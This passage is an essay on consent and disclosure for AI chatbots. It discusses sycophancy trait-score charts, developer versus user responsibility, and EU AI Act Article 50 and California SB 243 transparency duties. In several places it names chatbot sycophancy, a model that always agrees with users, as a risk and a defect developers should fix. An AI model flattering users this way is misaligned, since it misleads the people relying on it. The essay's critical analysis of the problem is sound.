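The philosopher Onora O'Neill disagrees more deeply with mainstream bioethics, which she thinks is preoccupied with informed consent and autonomy. She values consent mainly as a way to protect people from deception and coercion and to restore trust. She and Neil Manson argue that these purposes do not require everyone to be told about and understand every risk, and that it is enough for people to have ready access to the information if they suspect abuse.

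On O'Neill's view, a record of trait scores that users or investigators could inspect after something went wrong might be more valuable than a chart everyone has to look at. But people may never suspect a problem with a chatbot that always agrees with them. Critics of this view also point out that a doctor who sees that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should explain it again, even if nobody has deceived the patient.

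### Who is responsible after a warning?

Consent can also shift responsibility from the developer to the user. If a chart showed a long "sycophantic" wedge and the user still went on to use the model, the developer could argue that the user had accepted the risk. If the user had also written the system prompt, the developer could blame them for the behaviour itself. Institutional consent rules exist partly to make responsibility easier to assign, so a developer might have reason to collect clicks on a chart whether or not users understood it.

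Karny and colleagues (2026) present it as an advantage that their display could make interactions safer "without editing the model's behavior". This is helpful when users cannot change the model and the developer will not. But the developer is usually better placed to reduce sycophancy through training and testing than a user is to guard against it throughout a conversation. A patient's consent to the disclosed risks of surgery does not excuse a surgeon who operates carelessly, and showing users a chart of a problem should not excuse a developer who could reasonably have fixed it.

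Disclosure can also count against the developer. A company that has measured high sycophancy in its model and shown the score to users can hardly claim later that it did not know about the problem. Depending on the law, courts might treat a displayed score as a warning to the user, which would protect the company, or as evidence of a known defect, which would expose it to liability.

For some risks, individual consent may be the wrong protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of research on anonymised health records, where the main danger is a data breach. Few patients can judge how secure a database is, so technical safeguards and legal rules may protect them better than a consent form. Chatbot users similarly cannot check whether a trait score is accurate. They could make better use of a chart if independent testers had already verified it and ruled out the most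 dangerous behaviour.

### What the law requires people to be told

Current rules in the European Union and California mainly require companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Neither Article 50 of the EU's AI Act nor California's companion-chatbot law requires a forecast of a chatbot's character or a reading of its internal activity.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that users know they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person (consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). Users must be told by their first interaction at the latest, so this is a form of disclosure before use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's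 *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, the Commission's draft guidelines also apply the duty to AI agents.

A guide by SAIG mentions a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August. In the Commission's original proposal, this kind of delay applied only to the duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI therefore probably already applies to existing chatbots.

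Within Article 50, the rules on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation come closest to covering how a system works. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, organisations that use such systems must inform the people exposed to them about the system's operation. But the AI Act defines both kinds of system by their use of biometric data, such as faces or voices. The rules would therefore not cover a chatbot that infers a user's mood or gender from typed messages alone, as the model behind the Harvard dashboard did with gender.

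California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to give clear notice that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking otherwise. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the requirement, in section 22602 of the state's Business and Professions Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It excludes those used solely for customer service, among others, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure* (2025).

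Operators must also warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. They must maintain a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and publish it on their websites, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. This repeats the disclosure during use, but the information doesn't change when the chatbot's behaviour does. A company could meet these duties in both places without measuring the model's activations.
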